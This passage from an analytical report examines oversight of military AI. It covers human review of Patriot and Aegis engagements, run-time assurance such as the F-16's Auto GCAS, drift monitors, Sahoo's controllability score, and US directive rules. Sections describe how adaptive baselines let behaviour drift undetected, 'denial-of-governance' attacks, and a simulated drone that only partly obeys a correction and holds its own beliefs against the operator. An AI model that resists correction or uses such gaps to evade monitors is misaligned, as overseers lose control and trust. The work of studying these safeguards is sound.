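More rejections don't necessarily mean better supervision. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. *Machine Failing* attributes the accident partly to choices about software development. The incident is therefore a disputed example of people overruling a good machine, but it shows why a headquarters should record whether its rejections were correct.

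### When a veto costs lives

Human review can catch many mistaken shots and still do harm, because the reviewer may also stop necessary ones. Suppose a missile defence system raises 100 alarms and 18 of them are false, the same proportion as among the American Patriot engagements in 2003. An officer who stops half of the false alarms, but also a tenth of the real ones, prevents nine mistaken shots and lets about eight missiles through. If a mistaken shot kills two people and a missile that gets through kills ten, the officer saves 18 lives and loses about 82. The casualty figures and the officer's error rates are invented for illustration.

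Delay can lead to deaths even if every judgement is right. If twenty missiles arrive within two minutes, an officer who needs 30 seconds to review each one can review only four. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

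The argument is convincing for missile defence, where waiting is dangerous, but much weaker for strikes on buildings, which do not move. Delaying the strike on the school in Minab by an hour might have left enough time to look at a recent photograph.

### Training, displays and selective review

The cadets' results suggest that training helps, although the experiment can't separate the effect of West Point from the kind of person who goes there. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added scenarios that resembled the shootdowns. By 2017, however, courses were not much longer, and operators still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. Hawley reports that crews kept making similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He recommends prolonged practice on difficult cases, which is expensive, and concludes that a poorly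 trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system".

In the research that Richard and colleagues review, displays that revealed more about a system's workings tended to improve people's awareness and performance, but some also increased their mental load. Explanations could also make people rely on a system too much by making its output sound more plausible. Kane and Chaudhry raise this concern about language models, whose fluent recommendations come with precise coordinates and ranked targets. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained people such as pilots.

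*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American campaign group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Patriot case supports this only in part. The Army was able to change its training and add a second look, but operators still had few points at which they could influence an automatic engagement, because designers had chosen to build the system that way decades earlier.

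When officers receive more recommendations than they can check, selective review is the most practical solution. Suppose an officer can check 120 of 600 recommendations an hour and catches 75 percent of the errors in those they check. If they choose recommendations at random, they catch 15 percent of all errors. If software flags 100 recommendations an hour that contain 70 percent of the errors, and the officer checks those and 20 others at random, they catch about 53 percent.

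The random checks add little to that total, but they provide the only evidence about what the software fails to flag. Officers working in shifts would make 480 of them in 24 hours. If they found no errors, the rule for clean test records would put the error rate among unflagged recommendations below about 0.8 percent, allowing for the quarter of errors that officers miss. With 12,000 unflagged recommendations a day, up to 100 could still be bad. An enemy would also try to make a deception look routine so that the software never flagged it.

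## Technical limits and monitoring during operation

Software can check every recommendation, including the thousands that no officer opens. It can prevent an act, detect that a system has changed, or restore an earlier state, but doing one of these does little to achieve the others. In the maritime scenario, a program could block any order sending a frigate into a neighbour's waters, but it would leave a mislabelled minelayer on the map. An alarm could sound because the agent has almost stopped querying the submarine, but it wouldn't stop anyone from acting on the wrong label. Reloading the map as it stood at dusk would restore a known state, but it wouldn't bring back a ship that had already hit a mine.

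### Run-time assurance

The most developed way to prevent an act is run-time assurance, in which a separate, checked mechanism monitors an untrusted component and overrides it before the system breaks a stated limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides such a system into four parts. The primary controller does the main work and may be a person, a neural network or anything else. A monitor predicts the effects of the primary controller's commands. A backup controller has the sole task of keeping the system within the limit, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands take effect.

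Take a car heading for a wall. If it is $d$ metres away and can brake at $a$ metres per second squared, it can still stop as long as its speed $v$ satisfies

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

With $a$ at 8 and the wall 100 metres away, the highest safe speed is 40 metres a second. Suppose the driver holds a speed of 39. In a tenth of a second the car will have 96.1 metres left, where the limit is 39.2, so the monitor lets the driver continue. At that point, another tenth of a second would leave 92.2 metres and a limit of 38.4, so the switching rule hands control to the brakes, and the car stops about a metre from the wall. A monitor that waited until the car was about to touch the wall would act too late, so the safe region must exclude states in which the car has not yet crashed but can no longer stop in time.

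The monitor works the same way whatever the driver's reason for continuing. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the verification of the safety mechanism when somebody changes the primary controller. This should appeal to armies that want new models every month, because the evidence about the limit remains valid after each update. The earlier evidence about the quality of the system's advice no longer applies once the model changes.

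*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends adding run-time enforcement where engineers cannot prove enough about the whole system in advance. This enforcement still needs its own assurance case. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), engineers have to show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the backup can keep the system safe. They also have to analyse whatever the primary and the backup share, such as sensors, power and processors. A false radar track that causes an error in the agent may also cause one in its monitor. In nuclear plants, the established defence against shared software faults is to use systems of different design, according to *GURU* (2026).

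### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved an F-16 over Arizona after its student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

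Auto GCAS works much like the monitor in the car. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which pilots already know from training.

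The collision avoidance system's designers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling. It must also stay off if equipment it depends on has failed, since a bad navigation reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began within the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground. One pilot indicated that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

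In tests that ended in 2010, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. The $3/n$ rule puts the failure rate per recovery below about 0.18 percent in those conditions. The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air Force technicians were still servicing it in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

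Auto GCAS normally protects pilots who are trying to avoid the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights in September 2024, the software supervised the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI can also fly. The limits, used in various combinations, were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the edge of a forbidden area, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. As the aircraft approached a limit, the software gradually shifted weight from the pilot's commands to those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary, rather than switching abruptly.

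The software completed all 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden area, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the researchers' model. The guarantee was proved for the model, so the flights mainly tested whether the model resembled the aircraft closely enough. On their own, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent. A person flew every test, and an AI pilot might find weaknesses that a person would not.

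### No agreed safe action in command

Instruments can measure an aircraft's altitude, engineers know its laws of motion well, and one manoeuvre nearly always helps. A headquarters has few such advantages, and nobody has equivalent equations for predicting what an enemy will do. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning operators when a system nears the edge of its operating envelope, but concede that the edge can be hard to detect.

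*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most existing work focuses on protecting the vehicle, for instance from collisions. It tests whether a high-level order leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget, which is closer to the concerns of command. A naval version could block an order to send a frigate north without enough fuel to return, but it couldn't determine whether the convoy needs the frigate more than the port does.

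The lack of a safe backup is the more serious problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a recommendation is bad, $L$ the loss from carrying out a bad one, and $M$ the loss from blocking a good one. Blocking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{M}{L+M}$$

If a crash is 1,000 times worse than a needless pull-up, a collision-avoidance system should pull the aircraft up once the chance of a crash passes about 0.1 percent. In military command, however, holding back a good order may lose as many people as issuing a bad one. If so, a monitor should block an order only when the order is more likely to be bad than good, which would require the monitor to assess orders about as well as the commander does.

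Civilian agents can often stop safely when they cannot decide. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that manages the electrical systems of a fleet of service vehicles. When data are missing or the evidence conflicts, its supervisor blocks any action, gives a short explanation and calls a person, and the vehicle can presumably wait. If the maritime agent stops making recommendations while a missile approaches, the crew loses part of the 90 seconds it has. An officer who can check 120 recommendations an hour may also suddenly have to make 600 decisions unaided. Leaving every unit in place also carries risk, because the enemy keeps moving.

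Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues mention an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary at the same time, and may have to cross the boundary to avoid the ground. Most people would agree that avoiding the ground comes first. But an admiral who has ordered a task group to keep a strait open and stay out of a neighbour's waters may not have decided whether a frigate should enter those waters if that is the only way to dodge a torpedo.

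Some of the method should still transfer. Hobbs and colleagues describe layered designs with a monitor at each level, from controlling a single drone up to assigning tasks. The lower layers suit military drones well. For the top layer, someone would have to specify which assignments of forces are unsafe, which raises the oracle problem again, this time for plans. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language-model agents an open question, partly because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures, while older safety methods were designed for broken hardware or explicit errors in logic.

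### Rule checks before an action

A rule check requires agreement on what the system must not do, but not on the best action. Richard and colleagues describe checkers placed where a model's text becomes a command to another program. For example, an agent proposes a strike on a building, and the surrounding software turns the proposal into a record with fields for the target, weapon, time and authorising officer. The checker then checks whether that officer may approve this class of strike, whether the site is on the no-strike list, and whether the latest image of the site is less than, say, seven days old. *ADMITBench* (2026) similarly separates proposing from checking to evaluate language models that advise on industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator determines whether the action is eligible and, if not, reports the first test the action failed.

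A rule requiring recent images might have helped at Minab. A check against the outdated maps would have found no problem, whereas this rule would have sent somebody to look for a newer image, though that person would still have had to recognise a school in it.

The checker should get its facts from a source other than the agent. If the agent fills in the field "relief in place", the rule that a screening unit must wait for its relief only tests whether the agent wrote "yes", not whether the relief has arrived. A checker that assesses moves one at a time can also approve ten short moves that together leave a brigade without an escape route.

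Engineers can prove before deployment that a policy has certain properties, then quickly check each proposed action against the policy. Other methods give weaker guarantees. Because a language model's behaviour varies, some researchers write contracts that an agent must satisfy with at least a stated probability. If steps are independent, 99.9 percent compliance at each step still leads to a violation in about 5 percent of 50-step tasks. That rate may be acceptable for summarising reports, but hardly for observing a no-strike list, which a separate checker can enforce every time.

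Strict rules cause false alarms, a problem the designers of Auto GCAS took seriously. If a checker wrongly stops 5 percent of 600 recommendations an hour, officers have to override it 30 times an hour and will probably stop reading the reasons it gives.

### Telling a change from ordinary variation

To detect that an agent has changed, testers first need to know how much its behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues recommend running it repeatedly on the same task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording every step. Suppose the maritime agent queries the submarine in 30 of 100 replays of one recorded evening, and in 20 of 100 a month later. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of change. With 400 replays each time, the same gap in percentages would arise by chance only about once in a thousand.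 Overall scores may hide such changes, because an agent can become erratic on one type of contact while its average accuracy stays the same.

Replays take time, so drift detectors work on the stream of live behaviour. They summarise what the agent did in a recent period, such as the share of queries it sent to each source, and compare that with a baseline. One measure of the difference between two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

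$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{A_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{A_i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with nothing in common. Suppose the agent used to send 50 percent of its queries to the radar, 30 percent to the aircraft and 20 percent to the submarine, and now sends 50, 45 and 5 percent. The divergence is about 0.05. Whether that should raise an alarm depends on how much the shares usually differ between two ordinary weeks, which the baseline has to establish.

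A detector that checks 50 measures every hour, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, produces an average of 12 false alarms a day. An alarm is useful only if someone has the duty and authority to act on it, and that person will soon stop investigating if 12 a day are false. Hidden aims are even harder to detect from behaviour alone, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

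Many detectors update their baseline so that they don't sound the alarm whenever the fishing season begins. In work that Richard and colleagues cite, monitors with such adaptive baselines detected four kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did, among them goal drift and sudden rises in cost. But a baseline that updates itself can absorb a slow change. Suppose that every day it moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest observation:

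$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha(x_t - b_t)$$

If the behaviour $x$ shifts steadily by $r$ a day, the gap between behaviour and the moving baseline settles at $r/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, an agent that queries the submarine half a percentage point less often each day stays about 5 points from its baseline. An alarm set at 10 points never sounds, even though an agent that started at 40 percent would stop querying the submarine altogether after 80 days. A fixed baseline would catch this after about 20 days. Without one, an enemy who feeds the agent misleading experience could change its behaviour slowly enough to avoid detection. Keeping both baselines is therefore sensible, although changes in the weather will trigger some alarms on the fixed one.

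### A frozen reference copy

The baseline comparison doesn't show whether the agent or conditions at sea have changed. To separate the two, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a copy of the system exactly as it was at certification and regularly feeding it a sample of the live system's inputs. If both the live agent and the frozen copy label more contacts as trawlers in June, given the same inputs, the fishing season is the likely cause. If only the live agent has shifted, the cause is its memory or an update.

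The live agent and its frozen copy both vary from run to run, so the useful measure is how much more the agent differs from the copy than two runs of the copy differ from each other. If two runs of the copy differ on 9 percent of contacts, and the agent differs from the copy on 14 percent, only about 5 percentage points need an explanation.

Disagreement between the live agent and its frozen copy doesn't show which is right. The live agent may have learned something true about the enemy since certification, in which case the copy is out of date. A decoy that fools both produces no disagreement. If the agents choose their own sources, they also may not receive the same inputs, because a replay can use only recorded exchanges. The frozen copy might try to query the submarine at a moment when the live agent queried the aircraft, and nobody recorded what the submarine would have reported.

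### Records of origin and repair

When an alarm is justified, investigators need to find what caused the change. A provenance record stores each input's source, when the system obtained it and the path it took to get there. Researchers have extended a general web standard for such records to cover an agent's prompts and tool use, so that each output links back to the evidence behind it. The officer at midnight could then open the label "probable trawler" and see one blurred image and one report from the coastal service. The record would also reveal circular reporting, provided the ally's system passed on its provenance data.

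Such a record shows which items the agent used, but testers still need replays to find out which ones affected its decision. A report can also be false even when its source is known. The enemy's coastal service, for example, would appear in the record under its own name with an excellent history. One of Richard and colleagues' interviewees also described a trade-off between speed, accuracy and cost when software has to judge such logs quickly enough to control an agent.

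Provenance records are most valuable once someone discovers that a source is bad. Suppose the navy learns at 23:00 that the coastal service belongs to the enemy and sent its first false report at 18:00. Provenance records would let the navy list the dozen labels that depend on the service's reports and rebuild only those. Without the records, the safe course is to reload the map from before 18:00 and lose five hours of good observations. Richard and colleagues describe methods that trace a correction through summaries, shared copies and later actions.

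Corrections take time to spread. If 40 headquarters hold a copy of a false label, each acts on it once every 20 minutes, and the correction takes 10 minutes to reach them, together they make about 20 more decisions based on the false label. Restoring the software's state does not undo those decisions.

### Sahoo's control score

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) combines limits, monitoring and repair in one framework for military agents. It lists six ways people can lose control of an agent and gives each a measure between 0 and 1, where 1 means full control.

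| Failure | What the measure compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order | Intended and actual interpretation, with average distance $\bar d$ | $n_1 = 1-\bar d$ |
| It accepts a correction but barely changes course | Actual change as a share $C$ of the intended change, against a target $C^*$ | $n_2 = \min(C/C^*, 1)$ |
| It holds to its own beliefs against the operator's | Largest gap $E$ between the agent's and the operator's confidence | $n_3 = \max(1-E/E_{\max}, 0)$ |
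| Small actions add up to something irreversible | Running total $I$ of irreversibility scores, against a budget $B$ | $n_4 = \max(1-I/B, 0)$ |
| The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Time $T$ since the last confirmed briefing | $n_5 = \max(1-T/T_{\max}, 0)$ |
| Agents in a group set off defensive reactions in each other | Share of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders | $n_6$ = that share |

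The control score is the lowest of the six values, $\min(n_1, \dots, n_6)$. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, commanders check more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agents protect themselves and hold position, and below 0.2, they go into a preset safe state, such as a return to base. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions by removing its tools, so the agent can't bypass them by arguing. Commanders also occasionally send small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders to test whether the agents still respond.

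Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight drones that watch a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, and three drones accept it. The commander tells them to ignore the target. Two comply, but the third moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it. The commander then resets that drone's contested beliefs to neutral and blocks the false source, and a routine briefing at 45 minutes confirms the recovery.

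| Minute | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | $n_5$ | $n_6$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | | | | | | | 0.86 |

Taking the lowest value has an advantage over taking an average. At minute 28, the six measures average 0.78, which would have allowed a drone that was ignoring most of an order to continue under closer observation.

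### Checking the drone scenario

Sahoo invented the scenario and all its numbers, so the scenario can show whether the parts of the framework fit together, but not whether the score would track a real loss of control.

The $n_2$ values are not quite consistent. At the start, the drones carry out 92 percent of an intended change and $n_2$ is 0.92, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, the disobedient drone carries out 40 percent and $n_2$ is 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. At minute 33 the target is apparently 1 again. Sahoo requires at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones, but with either target the opening $n_2$ would have been 1. Without the rescaling, the score at minute 28 falls to 0.40, the edge of the level at which drones may only protect themselves and hold position.

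The rescaling also prevents a warning. The dashboard warns the commander when $n_2$ drops below 0.6, so at 0.67 it gives no warning about a drone that has disregarded most of a direct order. The belief measure alone brought the score down to 0.58. Had that measure stayed at 0.64, the drones would have remained free to take irreversible actions. Because the score is a minimum, it would have been 0.58 even if every drone had obeyed, so it did not reflect the combined effect of the two failures, contrary to what Sahoo writes. The group measure stays at 1.0 throughout, although one disobedient drone in eight should have lowered it to 0.875.

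The scenario also doesn't explain the recovery to 0.86. The irreversibility total can only rise, and by minute 33 it had used up 29 percent of the budget, which caps the score at 0.71. To reach 0.86, the commander would have had to roughly double the budget, from 5 to over 10. The framework allows commanders to top up the budget, but the scenario doesn't include a top-up. In addition, once a drone has used more than 40 percent of its budget, $n_4$ falls below 0.6 and the framework freezes the rest, so a commander who sets a budget of 5 has in effect granted about 2.

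These faults are mostly repairable, but the belief measure has a deeper one, because it penalises disagreement with the operator no matter who is right. Suppose the midnight officer is 90 percent sure that a contact is a trawler and the agent, correctly, gives that only a 10 percent chance. The gap is 0.8 and $n_3$ is 0.2 (taking $E_{\max}$ as 1, as the opening figures imply). The framework would restrict the agent for identifying the minelayer, and would also require it to defer if the officer insisted. If the enemy fools both into the same belief, the gap is zero and $n_3$ is 1. If Aegis correctly identified the airliner in the *Vincennes* case, as one account holds, this measure would have counted against it.

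Sahoo acknowledges that an operator may be mistaken or compromised, and leaves such cases to other monitoring and to higher authority. One can also defend the measure as a gauge of who is in charge rather than who is right. But then a high score does not show that the drones are watching the right thing, and a commander could easily assume that it does. The measure also requires operators to state a numerical confidence for every important assessment and keep it up to date, which would take up much of the attention they need for supervision.

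Some of the components look more useful on their own than the score. Comparing the change an officer ordered with the change that followed directly tests whether corrections work, and a running total of irreversible actions catches problems that checks of single actions miss. Both still need trials with real operators to set their thresholds, and Sahoo lists this calibration among the framework's main limitations.

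The lowest-of-six rule also lets an enemy trigger a restriction by lowering any one of the six measures. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance". An enemy who wanted to cross the river unseen could push one measure below 0.2, and the framework might recall the drones. An enemy could also fake evidence against a good sensor so that the commander deletes accurate beliefs, or make healthy drones appear not to follow commands so that the others isolate them. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping them secret and testing against these attacks. Secrecy is the least dependable of the three, since an enemy can learn what makes the drones turn back by watching them.

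## Approval and retesting inside defence ministries

A defence ministry must decide whether to permit the use of an adaptive system, such as a group of drones, and whether that permission still holds after the system's software or the enemy has changed. It makes this decision at three points. Approval of a design lets engineers build a system for a stated purpose. Approval to field lets units use the system in operations. Continuing permission to operate keeps the system in service, and ministries often grant this permission by taking no action.

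The navy might approve the design of an agent that keeps the shared map and chooses which sensors to query, then approve the finished agent for the fleet after 3,000 clean trials in winter. By August, the fishing boats are out, the supplier has replaced the language model, and the agent has accumulated months of stored labels. Both approvals are still on file, but the officer who takes over at midnight is relying on an agent that nobody has assessed since these changes.

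### Two senior reviews for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has unusually detailed public rules for the first two decisions. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice.

| Decision | Who decides | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Design, before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgement, keeps engagements within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. Test plans are in place. |
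| Fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Tests and training have shown this under realistic conditions. A monitoring regime is in place, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly. |
| Continued operation | Nobody, unless a modified version falls outside the earlier approval | No set list. The service that owns the weapon monitors it and tests any changes. |

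The tests have to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If testers take "adaptive" seriously, it isn't enough for a weapon to resist a fixed library of past attacks, as the Go programs that kept losing to new opponents suggest. The directive's definition of failure also includes the effects of decoys, spoofing, jamming and supply-chain infiltration, so a service can't excuse a wrong engagement by saying the enemy caused it.

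The directive asks only for "sufficient confidence" and sets no failure rate, number of trials or level of access for the mock enemy. Three officials could accept 300 failure-free trials for one weapon and insist on 30,000 for another, and both decisions would comply. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a jammer and a missile don't need the same evidence, but it also means outsiders can't tell from an approval how much testing preceded it.

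After initial operational tests, in which ordinary units try a weapon under realistic conditions, any further change must be tested to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. A modified version needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Including countermeasures was a good idea, because approval depends partly on what the enemy does. Read strictly, though, the clause covers only modified versions. If the enemy develops a new countermeasure while the software stays the same, the owner has to notice through monitoring and decide whether to retest, but neither senior review has to be repeated.

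The owning service is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial. A working group of officials from across the department can advise, but only when a service asks, and a service under pressure to deliver an update would have good reason not to ask.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. One exemption covers defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships, provided that they engage equipment rather than people and an operator can intervene. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles seems to qualify. The rule exempts these defences because waiting is dangerous, but they must still be tested. In 2003, however, a system of this sort made deadly mistakes by classifying friendly aircraft as missiles.

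### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That made the update due by 3 September, consistent with the "early September" date in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the rules.

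It is also unclear which way a revision would go. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it might relax the requirement for human judgement where autonomy is non-lethal or carries less risk, but the memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI, which the department lacks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them, because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Yearly reviews could be useful whatever the first revision contains, since the techniques the directive has to cover change quickly, and just over ten years passed between its first version and the 2023 one.

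Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems. He also raised a risk that ordinary safety analysis tends to miss. An enemy might deliberately cause an accident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces, and a hastily fielded system would be an obvious one to manipulate.

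Congress may set some of these rules itself. In 2026, a Senate committee approved its own rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive and leaves it more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass. Their legal form could matter as much as their content, because the board created by the January AI strategy can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The directive is department policy, so the board could apparently waive much of it at a monthly meeting, but not a rule that Congress had enacted.

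### Software that is not a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", as well as unarmed vehicles and cyber tools. The maritime agent, the software that ranks targets and the agents that defend an army's networks therefore do not have to pass either senior review.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones already selected. If a manufacturer builds ranking software into a missile battery, the software counts as part of the weapon, and the directive's testing rules apply but its senior reviews don't. The same software on a server at headquarters may not count as a weapon. An official's decision about how to buy the software could therefore change its category.

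The exclusion had two reasonable arguments behind it. One was that a person reviews each recommendation before a strike, but this safeguard depends on the person having the time and information to refuse, which the reviewers of targets in the Iran campaign may well have lacked. The other was that the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs can't personally review every piece of mapping software. That is a reason to choose carefully which systems go to senior officials, for example only those that recommend targets or move forces.

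DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also called Manual 5000.101, applies to AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons, so it covers a classifier that labels satellite images. Testers keep a set of cases that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in training, and enlarge it over time. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model. The programme manager must record which events will trigger new tests after fielding, and the test strategy must list the measures to repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test organisations must also support returning to an earlier version and make it possible to detect data drift promptly.

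The manual then excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This rules out language-model agents and policies learned by trial and error, so classifiers are the only learning systems among the four kinds that it fully covers. It still lists hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful "generated content", among the hazards that test plans must consider.

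| System | Senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects targets with a classifier | Required | Applies |
| Armed drone that selects targets with a policy learned by trial and error | Required | Excluded |
| Automatic missile defence with an operator watching | Exempt, but testing required | Applies if it uses AI or counts as autonomous |
| Classifier that labels satellite images at a headquarters | Not covered | Applies |
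| Language-model agent that ranks targets | Not covered | Excluded |

The February 2025 guidebook for developmental testing, the engineering tests that come before operational ones, does not fill the last row. It covers AI-enabled systems in general, but it is advisory and, like the manual, does not yet address generative AI.

The department's general instruction on operational testing presumably still applies to a language-model agent, and a careful programme manager could borrow most of the manual's methods. But the agent has no test procedure written for it, and no senior official has to sign off before anyone uses it, even though established test methods work worst for agents of this kind, according to Richard and colleagues.

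### Does a growing memory count as a change?

Whether the American texts treat an agent's new memories as a change depends on which clause one reads.

On the narrow reading, only something people do to a system counts as a change. The clause on new senior reviews refers to "modified versions", and an agent that officials approved with a memory is not modified when that memory fills up, just as a ship is not modified when its crew writes in the logbook. The owner would therefore not need a new review.

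The broad reading starts from the retesting rules, which require testers to identify and test any new "operating state" of a weapon. The directive's glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a stored label that alters what the agent does next is arguably part of its status. Taken literally, this is unworkable, because a memory of just 50 notes, each either present or absent, would have $2^{50}$ possible states, or about $10^{15}$. The drafters more likely had in mind a short list of modes, such as standby, search and fire, with a table of which mode can lead to which. They allowed for "appropriate and tailored" testing, so a team could group memories that have similar effects, but it would need to know which ones do.

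The monitoring clause gives the broad reading better support. Before fielding, officials must verify that somebody will watch for "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" and deal with any that might make the weapon fail. An agent's stored notes go into its model at every step along with the radar and sonar reports, so they are data inputs in the ordinary sense. The clause therefore applies even if nobody has modified anything. Manual 5000.101 also supports the broad reading, since DoD requires test plans to identify how a system's performance is changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests.

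The broad reading therefore seems right about monitoring and the narrow one about senior review. If so, the owner of an armed agent must monitor how its memory changes its behaviour and deal with any problem, but need not seek a new approval, however much that behaviour changes. Agents that store strategies, as the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment did, are arguably an exception, because strategies are much closer to instructions than a label such as "probable trawler" is. A service that lets a weapon write its own procedures would have some difficulty arguing that the weapon's algorithms were unchanged.

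A revised directive could settle the matter by defining a change by its effect on behaviour instead of its cause. This wouldn't affect the maritime agent, because it isn't a weapon and none of the directive's clauses apply to it.

### British, NATO and Chinese rules

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence. Software that ranks targets therefore falls within it whether or not anyone calls it a weapon, which avoids the American problem of definition. Major parts of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for their AI, and riskier projects generally need approval from more senior people. The publication doesn't provide a way to test an agent, though, and a system such as ASGARD, which changes every 8 to 12 weeks, would severely strain any process that required new approval for each change.

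In 2021, NATO members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and governability, which means that people can intervene and switch a system off. The principles resemble the American ethical principles but include nothing like the two senior reviews. Member states approve their own systems, so an allied headquarters may receive labels from agents that several ministries approved under different rules, with nobody responsible for approving the combination.

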